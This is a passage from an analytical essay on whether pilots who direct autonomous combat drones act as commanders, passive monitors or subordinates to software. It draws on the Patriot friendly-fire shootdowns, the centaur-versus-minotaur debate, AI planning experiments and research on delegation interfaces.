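The best-known military example is the Patriot, a US Army system that uses radar and ground-launched missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

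John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human causes. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 percent, were of the friendly aircraft. That is an alarmingly high error rate for launch orders, but it doesn't measure the risk to a passing friendly jet, because it excludes friendly aircraft that crews tracked and didn't shoot at.

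The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to confuse with a target. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic.

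When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its attitude after using that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley warned about the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

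#### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew below was protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules also allowed it to fire in self-defense. The crew's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on the threat from Iraq.

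The battery crew then queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that answers a coded radio signal. They got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without the aircrew being warned. The battery crew could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US.

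The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired on the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little practice at spotting false alarms. The Ministry of Defence described the crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, called them newly trained, and both may be correct.

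The crew did make a cross-check, but the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying something as hostile, so the check added little independent evidence. A CCA pilot might have the same problem when trying to confirm a drone's identification using a display fed by that drone.

#### The Hornet

After the first shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone readied a launcher, which gave people time to double-check.

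Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the units below were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target where the system had predicted one and found the Hornet.

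The officer was actively giving orders, not passively approving the system's actions, but either didn't know what mode the system was in or forgot it under pressure. A CCA pilot could make a similar mistake by moving a drone's patrol area closer to an unknown aircraft, forgetting that the drone may engage without the pilot's approval. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and blamed it on hindsight.

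#### Crews, training and design

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained the officers who controlled Patriot fire mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel also found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

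Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that contractors settle the design early and hear from soldiers only late in development, when changes are difficult and expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway. If Ding is right, bad design contributed a lot to the passivity of Patriot crews, and there is more hope that designers can avoid it with CCA tablets by testing them early with pilots.

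The shootdowns are strong evidence that people under time pressure can defer to a machine, especially after training to trust it, but much weaker evidence that directing more machines causes this deference. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one track to judge and lacked time and independent information.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the commander view can point out that Patriot crews had narrow choices. Hawley complained that automatic mode was mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators could influence the decision to fire. A CCA pilot, by contrast, sets the drone's task. In the February 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot chose when to send the drone on patrol and when to have it engage. On this view, a pilot who accepts defaults is not merely monitoring, because the pilot helped decide what purpose those defaults would serve. The view also fits Endsley and Kiris's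 finding that people who keep more control lose less awareness.

The reply works as long as the pilot keeps setting tasks. In a fast fight, the drones may start proposing the tasks, leaving the pilot only to accept or reject them, which is much closer to the Patriot crew's position. The Army later added a "Weapon Safe" setting that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, but an operator can still consent without thinking.

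Another reply is that software is far more capable now. A drone that rarely needs help takes little attention, so adding one need not greatly increase the manager's workload, as the argument assumes. Better software also makes defaults safer. For example, the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, and modern software could take that into account.

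Hawley had heard this before and summed it up as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He agreed that the technology was improving but thought the human problems remained. If failures are rare, people get less practice at noticing them. Hawley and colleagues cited research in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and that AI adds new difficulties because it is hard to understand and its limits are hard to see.

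Very reliable software could make the whole force safer even if pilots handled each rare failure worse. If failures became a hundred times rarer, that might well be a good trade. It would be a reason to accept that pilots are monitors rather than commanders.

A third reply is that human flight leads routinely rely on defaults. A lead doesn't check every turn a wingman makes, and nobody calls the lead a passive monitor for that. This is also an objection to the claim that accepting defaults is incompatible with command. It seems right, though limited, because commanders have to leave most things to others.

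However, a flight lead usually knows what a wingman is likely to do, because they have had similar training and discussed past flights. To rely on a CCA in the same way, a pilot would need to understand its software about as well.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. The Patriot is a discouraging precedent. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the training hadn't become substantially longer, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

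## The case that machines will direct the humans

A pilot who approves everything the drones propose is still formally in command of them. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many military teams to go further, with software giving the orders and people carrying them out. They were responding to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

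### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre uses the centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body, as an image for teams in which people lead and machines supply speed and strength. He took it from "centaur chess", another name for freestyle games between teams of people and computers. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he wrote that such teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

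He argues that machines are good at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely. People cope better with complex and unexpected situations and can make the moral judgments war often requires, so a mixed team can beat either one alone. His model case is C-RAM, an American rapid-fire gun that uses radar and a computer to shoot down incoming rockets and shells. It could fire without human help, but US doctrine requires a person to authorize the engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

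In a minotaur team, named after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, the machine does the cognitive work and people do the physical work. Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is an Amazon warehouse, where software selects what to ship and uses handheld devices to send workers to fetch it. The software also scatters the stock around the building to save time, so the workers couldn't find anything without it. The military equivalent might be a gun crew that hauls and loads the weapon while a computer selects the targets.

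### Why the machine might end up on top

Seeing, walking and picking things up have proved much harder to automate than chess and mathematics, which early AI researchers thought would be the difficult part. Software can already rank targets using drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, while robots struggle with mud, snow and stairs. An army that automates whatever it can may therefore automate some of its officers' work before it automates the infantry's.

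As both sides automate, battles get faster and people have less time to decide. An army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that minotaurs will beat centaurs, and that armed forces will adopt minotaurs for that reason.

A machine can direct people without having any formal rank. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure in a window as a threat. Its software draws on drones and other sensors that the soldier can't see, and it has usually been right. Few soldiers would contradict it. Sparrow and Henschke think advice like this will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's own example of a centaur, is already a minotaur, because the operator is so unlikely to overrule it.

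This part of the argument conflates two kinds of deference. Automation bias is a mistake that training can reduce. But Sparrow and Henschke also say it may be wrong to overrule a machine that has a better view of the battle, and a soldier who defers for that reason isn't making a mistake. Training shouldn't discourage that deference, so if the software becomes good enough, even perfectly trained soldiers will mostly do what it recommends.

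### Objections to being commanded by a machine

Sparrow and Henschke expect ethical as well as military pressure to accept minotaurs. If machine direction prevents friendly fire and keeps more soldiers alive, commanders have a strong reason to use it, because they owe their troops protection. A country fighting for a just cause also has a reason to field the force most likely to win.

Sparrow and Henschke raise several objections themselves. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. It is hard to see how a machine could respect a soldier's free will, so a soldier it sends into battle seems to be a mere tool. Another comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Power is less arbitrary when its holder has to justify it to the people affected, and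 a machine arguably can't take part in that exchange. It can print out a reason, but, as Sparrow put it in their interview about the article, machines "don't have skin in the game".

They answer both objections by arguing that human command has the same features. Officers also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and soldiers consented to this when they enlisted.

The reply seems only partly successful. Soldiers who enlisted to serve under human officers didn't obviously consent to serve under software. A soldier can also plead with an officer, and a court can punish one. Sparrow makes a similar point in a later podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that computers will not stand trial for war crimes or be able to explain a death to a grieving relative. According to the 2023 article, the law can be expected to assign responsibility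 to a human further up the chain of command. That would give the relatives someone to blame, though that person may have had little to do with the decision.

Sparrow and Henschke also point out that anyone who objects to minotaurs will find it hard to defend autonomous weapons. If a machine shouldn't be able to send our soldiers to their deaths, it is difficult to explain why it should be able to choose which enemy soldiers to kill.

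### Scharre's reply

Scharre and Sparrow (2023) discussed the article in *AI*, a podcast from the US Army War College. Scharre praised it and conceded a good deal. He said chess programs had become so strong that the human partner "just gets in the way", which undercuts the chess analogy he had relied on in 2015. He offered a replacement from the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who now speaks of a "shepherd", a person who chooses which AI system to use for which job.

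Scharre replied mainly that armed forces can choose how they use the technology. There may be tasks that only people should do, even if machines would do them better, and he regards decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also observed that the Pentagon was adopting AI slowly and spending about 1 percent of its budget on it. He expected officers to be wary of software whose moves they couldn't understand, however well it played.

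This reply does not address Sparrow and Henschke's argument, which is about what happens to armies that choose differently from their rivals. An army that loses battles because it keeps humans in charge may not keep them there for long. Scharre seems to take this problem seriously. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that competition between armed forces strongly pushes them to remove people from some combat decisions. He could imagine people several decades from now directing a battle the way a coach directs a game from the sidelines.

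Scharre still thought human control was worth keeping, above all to stop a conflict from escalating. An officer can tell a soldier to use force in self-defense but not to start a war, and the soldier will understand roughly what that means. He wasn't confident that AI would. Sparrow also firmly opposes letting a machine start a war. The two men disagree less about what should happen than about how many lower-level decisions people will manage to keep.

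### The argument in the cockpit

Sparrow and Henschke concede that the air is an exception. Flying through open sky is much easier for a machine than crossing a forest, and an aircraft doesn't have to handle objects. The X-62A flights support this point, since software handled both the flying and the tactics. A minotaur needs a human body because robots are poor substitutes, but a fighter with good software doesn't need one.

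The contrast between heads and bodies implies that machines will replace pilots, not command them. Sparrow told Scharre that there are probably "not too many more generations left" of crewed combat aircraft. The people most likely to become the minotaur's body are on the ground. A mechanic who refuels and rearms a CCA between missions works to the aircraft's schedule, and if software planned those missions, it is in effect also planning the mechanic's day.

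For now, though, pilots are still in the cockpit, and the argument from automation bias applies fully to them. Suppose software sends an F-22 pilot a ranked list of five targets, with a drone assigned to each. The pilot can remove any target from the list, but hasn't seen the contacts that the software left out and may not have time to question the ranking. Sparrow named threat assessment in air combat as a task in which people already rely on machines to set priorities, and he thought it would take "a brave human being" to override them.

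Two flight tests in 2025 came close to having a machine direct a human. In late May and early June, the Swedish planemaker Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen at long range. The agent maneuvered the jet and then cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Defense News (2025) describes it as "recommending missile shots". Helsing calls the agent Centaur, but because it flies the jet and prompts a person to shoot, its role looks more like that of a minotaur's head, directing a human body.

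In August, American pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s worked with an AI "air battle manager" called Starsage. A human air battle manager watches the radar picture and tells pilots where to fly. Starsage confirmed that pilots were following the mission plan and warned them of enemy aircraft nearby. According to ExecutiveBiz, it also connected them to human battle managers when needed. This work is closer to a lookout's than a commander's, though Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) makes the test sound like a change of command.

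### AI planners since 2023

The premise that AI is good at the thinking side of war is much better supported now than when the article appeared. The best evidence from air operations is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies' AI tools and military crews work on the same planning problems.

In the second experiment, in summer 2025, an algorithm and a human team matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the algorithm's options weren't usable. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day, which is the kind of error a pilot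 could catch by looking at the sky.

The Department of War reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing one company's output in the same hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each solution. In practice, other software would have to choose the few that a person sees. This supports Sparrow and Henschke's argument, because the software would make most of the decision by choosing the shortlist.

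In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the US, Canada and Britain worked on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans. Evaluators judged 48 percent of those plans viable, compared with 97 percent for the best AI tool. The tools were also up to 90 percent faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

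Those figures somewhat overstate the machines' advantage. The Air Force deliberately took its crews outside their normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 97 percent figure is for the best of six tools, whose developers had carefully reformatted the briefing documents for it. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Still, an enemy won't present only familiar problems, so a tool that handles unfamiliar ones better has a real advantage.

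The tests continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions in another battle-management experiment. In the DASH event described in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), AI processed the data while a Space Force member led the crew.

Scharre's point about slow adoption has held up less well. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven, a military data and targeting platform, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that the head of Air Force special operations said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same campaign. Sparrow predicted in 2023 that people would quickly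 adopt technology that saves their lives.

An AI general is further off. Sparrow and Henschke say it depends on simulations accurate enough to train one. A senior Air Force official said on November 30, 2026 that AI will transform military wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Better wargames would help, but a general trained on them would still face an enemy who might not behave as simulated.

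The other half of the contrast is that robots are poor at physical work, which has probably changed less on land than in the air. If ground robots caught up, soldiers would have less reason to fear doing physical work under a machine's direction. Sparrow and Henschke suggest better robots as a way to avoid minotaurs, but warn that software able to handle a muddy battlefield might also be better at command.

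### Who is in charge?

Job titles don't show whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke admit that the answer also depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad that takes orders from software may look like a minotaur, while the brigade around it looks like a centaur because a human commander set the software's objectives. It is more useful to ask, for one person and one program, who sets the goals, whether the person can refuse, and how often the person does.

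The first consideration is who sets the goals, because approval alone is weak evidence of who is in command. A general may approve nearly everything the staff recommends and still be in command, because the staff is working toward the general's objectives. In the third DASH experiment, people wrote the "commander's intent" that the AI tools received, so the tools were doing staff work. A pilot who receives both the objective and the plan from software is in a weaker position, even with the option to reject them.

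To have a real ability to refuse, a person needs enough time, some independent information, and superiors who won't treat every mistaken refusal as insubordination. A C-RAM operator who has seconds to decide and sees only the system's own display has a veto mostly in theory. By contrast, a pilot in an earlier DARPA test was clearly in charge of an AI assistant. According to The War Zone, he switched it off before it could help because he was convinced, perhaps wrongly, that it would put him in danger.

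The rate at which pilots reject the software's proposals is hard to interpret. A pilot who rejects 2 percent may be careless, or the other 98 percent may be good. An air force could test this by planting bad proposals in exercises, such as using an infrared missile on a cloudy day, and counting how many the pilots catch and how many good proposals they reject. If pilots approve the bad proposals about as readily as the good ones, the software is effectively in command, even if the rules assign command to the pilots.

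With practice, pilots might also get better at refusing. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke compares this to training in the law of war. He supposes that many officers once thought it impossible to teach soldiers when to question an order, but armed forces now teach it routinely.

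## The case that the role depends on how tasks are delegated

DARPA expected automation to free pilots for command. Bainbridge warned that it would leave operators monitoring the machines, and Sparrow and Henschke expect automation to end up giving the orders. Other researchers think pilots' role also depends on what they can tell the drones to do, how detailed those instructions can be, and which decisions need their approval. Even with excellent aircraft, an air force could turn its pilots into monitors by giving them a poor way to issue orders.

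Christopher Miller, of the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed the best-known design of this kind, called Playbook. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), they argue that people should be able to delegate to machines much as they delegate to each other. To make this possible, the human and the machine must share a breakdown of each task into smaller tasks, so that the human can give orders at whichever level suits the situation.

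### Calling a play

In Playbook, a play is a named plan for machines, with gaps that the human can fill or leave to the software. Similarly, a football coach can call a play by name because the players have practiced it. They know roughly where to run and work out the rest when they see what the other team does.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The user first picks one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial". The software already has an outline of that mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and perhaps also strike air defenses. The user has to add only a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then press "Finish Plan" and let the software work out the rest, or settle more details, such as whether the aircraft fly in together or spread out. A workable plan for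 several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the user picks a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software has to report that the plan is impossible.

Later systems have used the same method. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, in which one operator directs air, ground and sea vehicles by calling plays. When the operator calls for surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors.

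Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, which people can combine. For a patrol that protects a tanker aircraft, they might look like this:

- a goal: "Keep enemy aircraft away from the tanker."
- a plan: "Fly an oval north of the tanker."
- something to avoid: "Don't cross the border."
- something to include: "Keep one drone in the area at all times."
- a policy, which ranks outcomes in advance: "Staying hidden matters more than identifying every contact."

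Goals and plans can produce very different behavior. If an enemy fighter goes around the patrol and approaches the tanker from the south, a drone given only the plan should keep flying its oval, because under Miller's rule a subordinate follows a plan regardless of the outcome. One given only the goal should leave the oval and stop the fighter by any means available. A pilot who gives one kind of order but means the other could lose the tanker or start a fight by accident.

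### One patrol, three orders

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants two CCAs to fly a combat air patrol over a stretch of coast. The pilot could call the same play in more or less detail.

| Order | What the pilot specifies | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The patrol play and the area | Routes, altitudes, use of radar, the response to an unknown aircraft, and when to go home for fuel |
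| With limits | The play and the area, plus: keep one drone there at all times, use only one radar at a time, don't cross the border, and ask before turning toward an unknown aircraft | Routes, altitudes, which drone uses its radar, and when the drones trade places |
| Detailed | All of those limits, plus: each drone's route and altitude, which one uses radar, when they trade places, how much fuel to keep, and which drone approaches an intruder once the pilot agrees | Exact turns and speeds, and small changes to avoid bad weather or a collision |

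When an unknown aircraft appears, the pilot who gave the brief order finds out what the drones will do by watching them. This is close to monitoring, although the pilot did choose the patrol. The pilot who set limits gets a question and has to interrupt other work to answer it. The pilot who gave the detailed order gets the same question but already knows what will happen after a "yes". But if the aircraft comes from a direction the pilot hadn't planned for, the planned response may be wrong, and the pilot will have to change it quickly.

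More detail therefore doesn't always give the pilot more control. A detailed order takes longer to give, and events can make it obsolete in more ways. For this patrol, the order with limits is probably best, because the pilot keeps the decision with the largest consequences and leaves most of the others to the software. The right amount of detail also depends on the software. Miller advises giving more explicit instructions when there is doubt about what the subordinate can do, so a pilot might use detailed orders with a new program and briefer ones after a few months.

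### Task-based guidance in Munich

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, a university of the German armed forces, has studied similar orders in aircraft simulators. In the group's method, task-based guidance, the pilot gives a task to software on the drone, and the software plans and carries out the steps. Dudek and Schulte write in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* that the pilot must always supply an action and a target, such as "reconnoiter" and "that building". The pilot can also set constraints, such as a deadline or a camera angle, or leave them for the software to choose.

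Dudek and Schulte also say the software should check whether a task is feasible and offer the pilot an alternative if it isn't, describe its plan to the pilot before it starts, and report success or failure at the end. For tasks that cover a wide range of actions, they suggest that the pilot help choose the actions along the way, because a person who contributes may stay more alert than one who only watches. The idea fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation of why people lose awareness, but Dudek and Schulte had not yet tested it.

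In an earlier fast-jet simulator experiment by the same group, the pilot gave one complex task to a whole team of drones, which divided the work among themselves. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, report that this much autonomy harmed situation awareness and control and led to complacency.

They then built a system that let the pilot assign tasks to a single drone, a team, or anything in between, and planning software filled in the rest. German Air Force pilots tried it in a jet simulator. Assigning a task to a team was faster and left less room for error, but in some situations the pilots needed to assign tasks at a lower level. The pilots also found the system transparent. The two experiments were separate, so comparing them is only suggestive, but the results fit the view that pilots in the same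 kind of cockpit can have different roles depending on how they delegate.

### Plans at the level a pilot needs

Delegating at several levels also requires a display that shows plans at several levels. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes one designed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for a fighter pilot who directs several drones. The top of the display shows the estimated chance that the mission will succeed. Two figures below it show how well the plan meets the objectives and how risky it is. The next row down has icons for things such as timing, use of resources and danger to the pilot's own jet, each of which turns yellow or red if something goes wrong. Details such as engine status stay hidden unless the pilot asks for them.

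In their example, eight drones are flying to attack an airfield when a missile launcher appears near the runway. The estimated chance of success drops, and the planning software offers two new plans side by side. In a case like this, one plan might be more likely to hit the targets and the other more likely to bring the drones back. The pilot can compare them quickly and make a real command decision based on what the mission is for.

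The decision is also narrow, because software wrote both plans and calculated the figures the pilot uses to compare them. If the risk estimate is wrong, even a fully attentive pilot may choose badly. The shortlists in the DASH planning experiments had the same weakness.

Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, showed a mock-up to German Air Force pilots in a workshop. The pilots wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, to limit their own workload. They preferred to change a plan by, for example, adjusting the acceptable risk or prioritising the tasks over the timing. They also wanted to give standing instructions, such as "Always keep 50% of UAV within X miles to ownship" (the pilot's own jet). They may change their minds after flying with the system, but in the workshop they asked for a few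 powerful choices rather than many small ones.

### Assistance that adapts to workload

With adaptive automation, a machine takes over more of the work when a person is overloaded and gives it back when the load falls. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, designed such a system for a helicopter whose commander also directs several drones and so becomes what they call a "mission manager". The software acts as an extra crew member, and its basic rule is to leave the crew alone for as long as possible. If the crew neglect the most important task, the software draws their attention to it. If they are too busy to deal with it, the software makes the task easier, perhaps by offering a solution that they can accept with one button. It takes over only if the crew can't cope and the risk is high, as it might if they forgot a landing check.

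To follow these rules, the software has to estimate how busy the crew are. It works out their current tasks from what they press, look at and say, and combines the demands of those tasks on eight mental resources, such as listening to speech and making hand movements. It also estimates the demands of the rest of the mission plan to predict when the crew will have too much to do. A related system, in *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness*, estimates what a fighter pilot knows about the situation and gives an alert when that knowledge seems badly out of date. The alerts improved performance when the situation changed in a way the pilot couldn't have predicted.

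Adaptive automation partly reverses the roles in Playbook, since the software decides or suggests how much of the work to hand over. This saves the pilot the effort of managing the automation, but the pilot's job may change during a busy minute without the pilot noticing until afterwards. Designers can reduce this danger by letting the pilot adjust the division of work. DLR (2025) tested a display that allows this with 19 commercial pilots. The display can assign tasks to the pilot or the assistance systems automatically, but the pilot can change the assignments.

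Another option is for the machine to offer help and wait for an answer. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026), a small trial with a simulated Rafale, a French fighter. Participants flew strike missions without help, with a simple autopilot, and with an AI that offered to take over the flying. Average performance was 64 percent without help, 81 percent with the autopilot and 89 percent with the AI. Self-rated workload fell slightly, from 14.4 out of 20 without help to 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the AI.

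These results are encouraging but weak. Participants flew the three versions in that order and then repeated the sequence, always with the same mission scenario, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The trial also had no version in which the AI took over without asking, so it can't show whether having the choice helped.

### The Army's test of displays and handoffs

In a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four computer tasks at once. The aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, watched for warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a novice or slightly better. The automation responded to a computer model's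 estimate of the aviator's workload.

Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. In two of them, handoffs were voluntary, so the system suggested handing over a task or taking it back and the aviator decided. In the other two, the system made the switch itself and the aviator could not overrule it. The display was either "transparent" or "opaque". Only the transparent one had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered the automation, along with some control over how the automation made decisions. The researchers froze the task several times and asked questions to test the aviators' awareness.

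The averages below come from the study by Vogl and colleagues, who reversed the scores for multitasking efficiency and radio performance in their analysis. Both scores are shown here as positive numbers, so higher is better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
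| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The clearest finding is that aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handoffs. This isn't very surprising, because one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated, and people are more likely to remember a change they made themselves. But a mission manager needs to know which tasks are automated. Voluntary handoffs were also associated with much better radio scores and better results on the study's measures of trust.

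The findings on the display are much harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel raised workload, harmed multitasking and weakened awareness, and they recommend opaque displays for demanding phases of flight. Yet in their own averages, aviators with the panel multitasked more efficiently and were much better at projecting what came next. Self-rated workload hardly differed. Only comprehension was clearly better with the opaque display, mainly when the handoffs were forced. A mix-up over the reversed scores might explain the conflict, but Vogl and colleagues don't address it. Until someone resolves it, the study supports letting pilots approve handoffs but gives little reason to hide information from them.

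The experiment also differed greatly from a CCA mission, since it involved no drones and the aviators were handing over their own tasks. The closest military parallel is probably the switch in the VENOM F-16s, which lets the pilot decide when the AI flies.

### Penney's complaint about the American program

A good method of delegation is useful only if an air force builds it into its aircraft. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that supports air power, argued in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022) that the US Air Force was not doing this. She wrote that developers were concentrating on mission tasks, such as sensing and maneuvering, and neglecting how the aircraft would work with people. She thought that teaming would matter more to a collaborative combat aircraft's success in combat than its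 weapons and sensors. She also warned that engineers couldn't add teaming at the end, because it interacts with all the other autonomy software.

Penney surveyed combat pilots and found "great skepticism" about whether CCAs would help in a fight or just create new problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*. She wanted pilots involved from the beginning. Much as Miller does, she wanted them to be able to switch between kinds of control during a mission. She also wanted the drone controls built into the fighter's own software.

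Developments in 2025 and 2026 have partly settled this question. Pilots are clearly more involved than Penney found them to be in 2022. CCAs now have a tactics unit, license fees depend partly on operators' feedback, and F-22 pilots have directed drones in flight.

There is much less evidence on teaming. The F-22 pilot in the February 2026 flight used a separate tablet, which is not the integration Penney asked for. Public accounts of the F-22 flights mostly cover mission tasks, listing commands and maneuvers. They don't show whether a pilot could switch easily between brief and detailed orders, or how this affected the pilot's attention. The Air Force won't choose its main software supplier until 2027, so it still has time to make teaming part of the competition.

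### Choice costs attention

The main objection to the delegation view is that every choice takes some of the pilot's attention. Miller accepts that a supervisor's workload falls as the supervisor delegates more authority. A pilot who delegates nearly all of it has little left to command, but for one who keeps too much, directing the drones becomes a second full-time job. According to this objection, a designer can choose a point between passive monitoring and overload but can't avoid the trade-off.

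Supporters of Playbook can reply that pilots may choose a different level of detail for each task. But pilots are busiest in combat, and busy pilots will tend to give the briefest orders. Even with this flexibility, pilots who act as commanders in training could therefore become monitors in war.

Some choices are worth far more attention than others. Pilots can make many of them before takeoff, when they have more time, by writing limits into a play. A standing instruction to keep half the drones nearby could replace dozens of approvals. Careful delegation can also reduce how much the pilot needs to hear. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. He would let delegation shape what the machine reports. For example, a drone with orders to stay in one area might interrupt the pilot only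 if it had to leave.

This makes the trade-off less severe but may not remove it. Choices made before takeoff cover only the situations that the pilot foresaw, and an enemy has good reason to create others. In the Army study, voluntary handoffs improved comprehension without a clear increase in self-rated workload, but the aviators' perception of the current state got worse, with average scores falling from about 0.64 to 0.56. Deciding whether to hand over a radio task is also much simpler than deciding how two drones should respond to an intruder.

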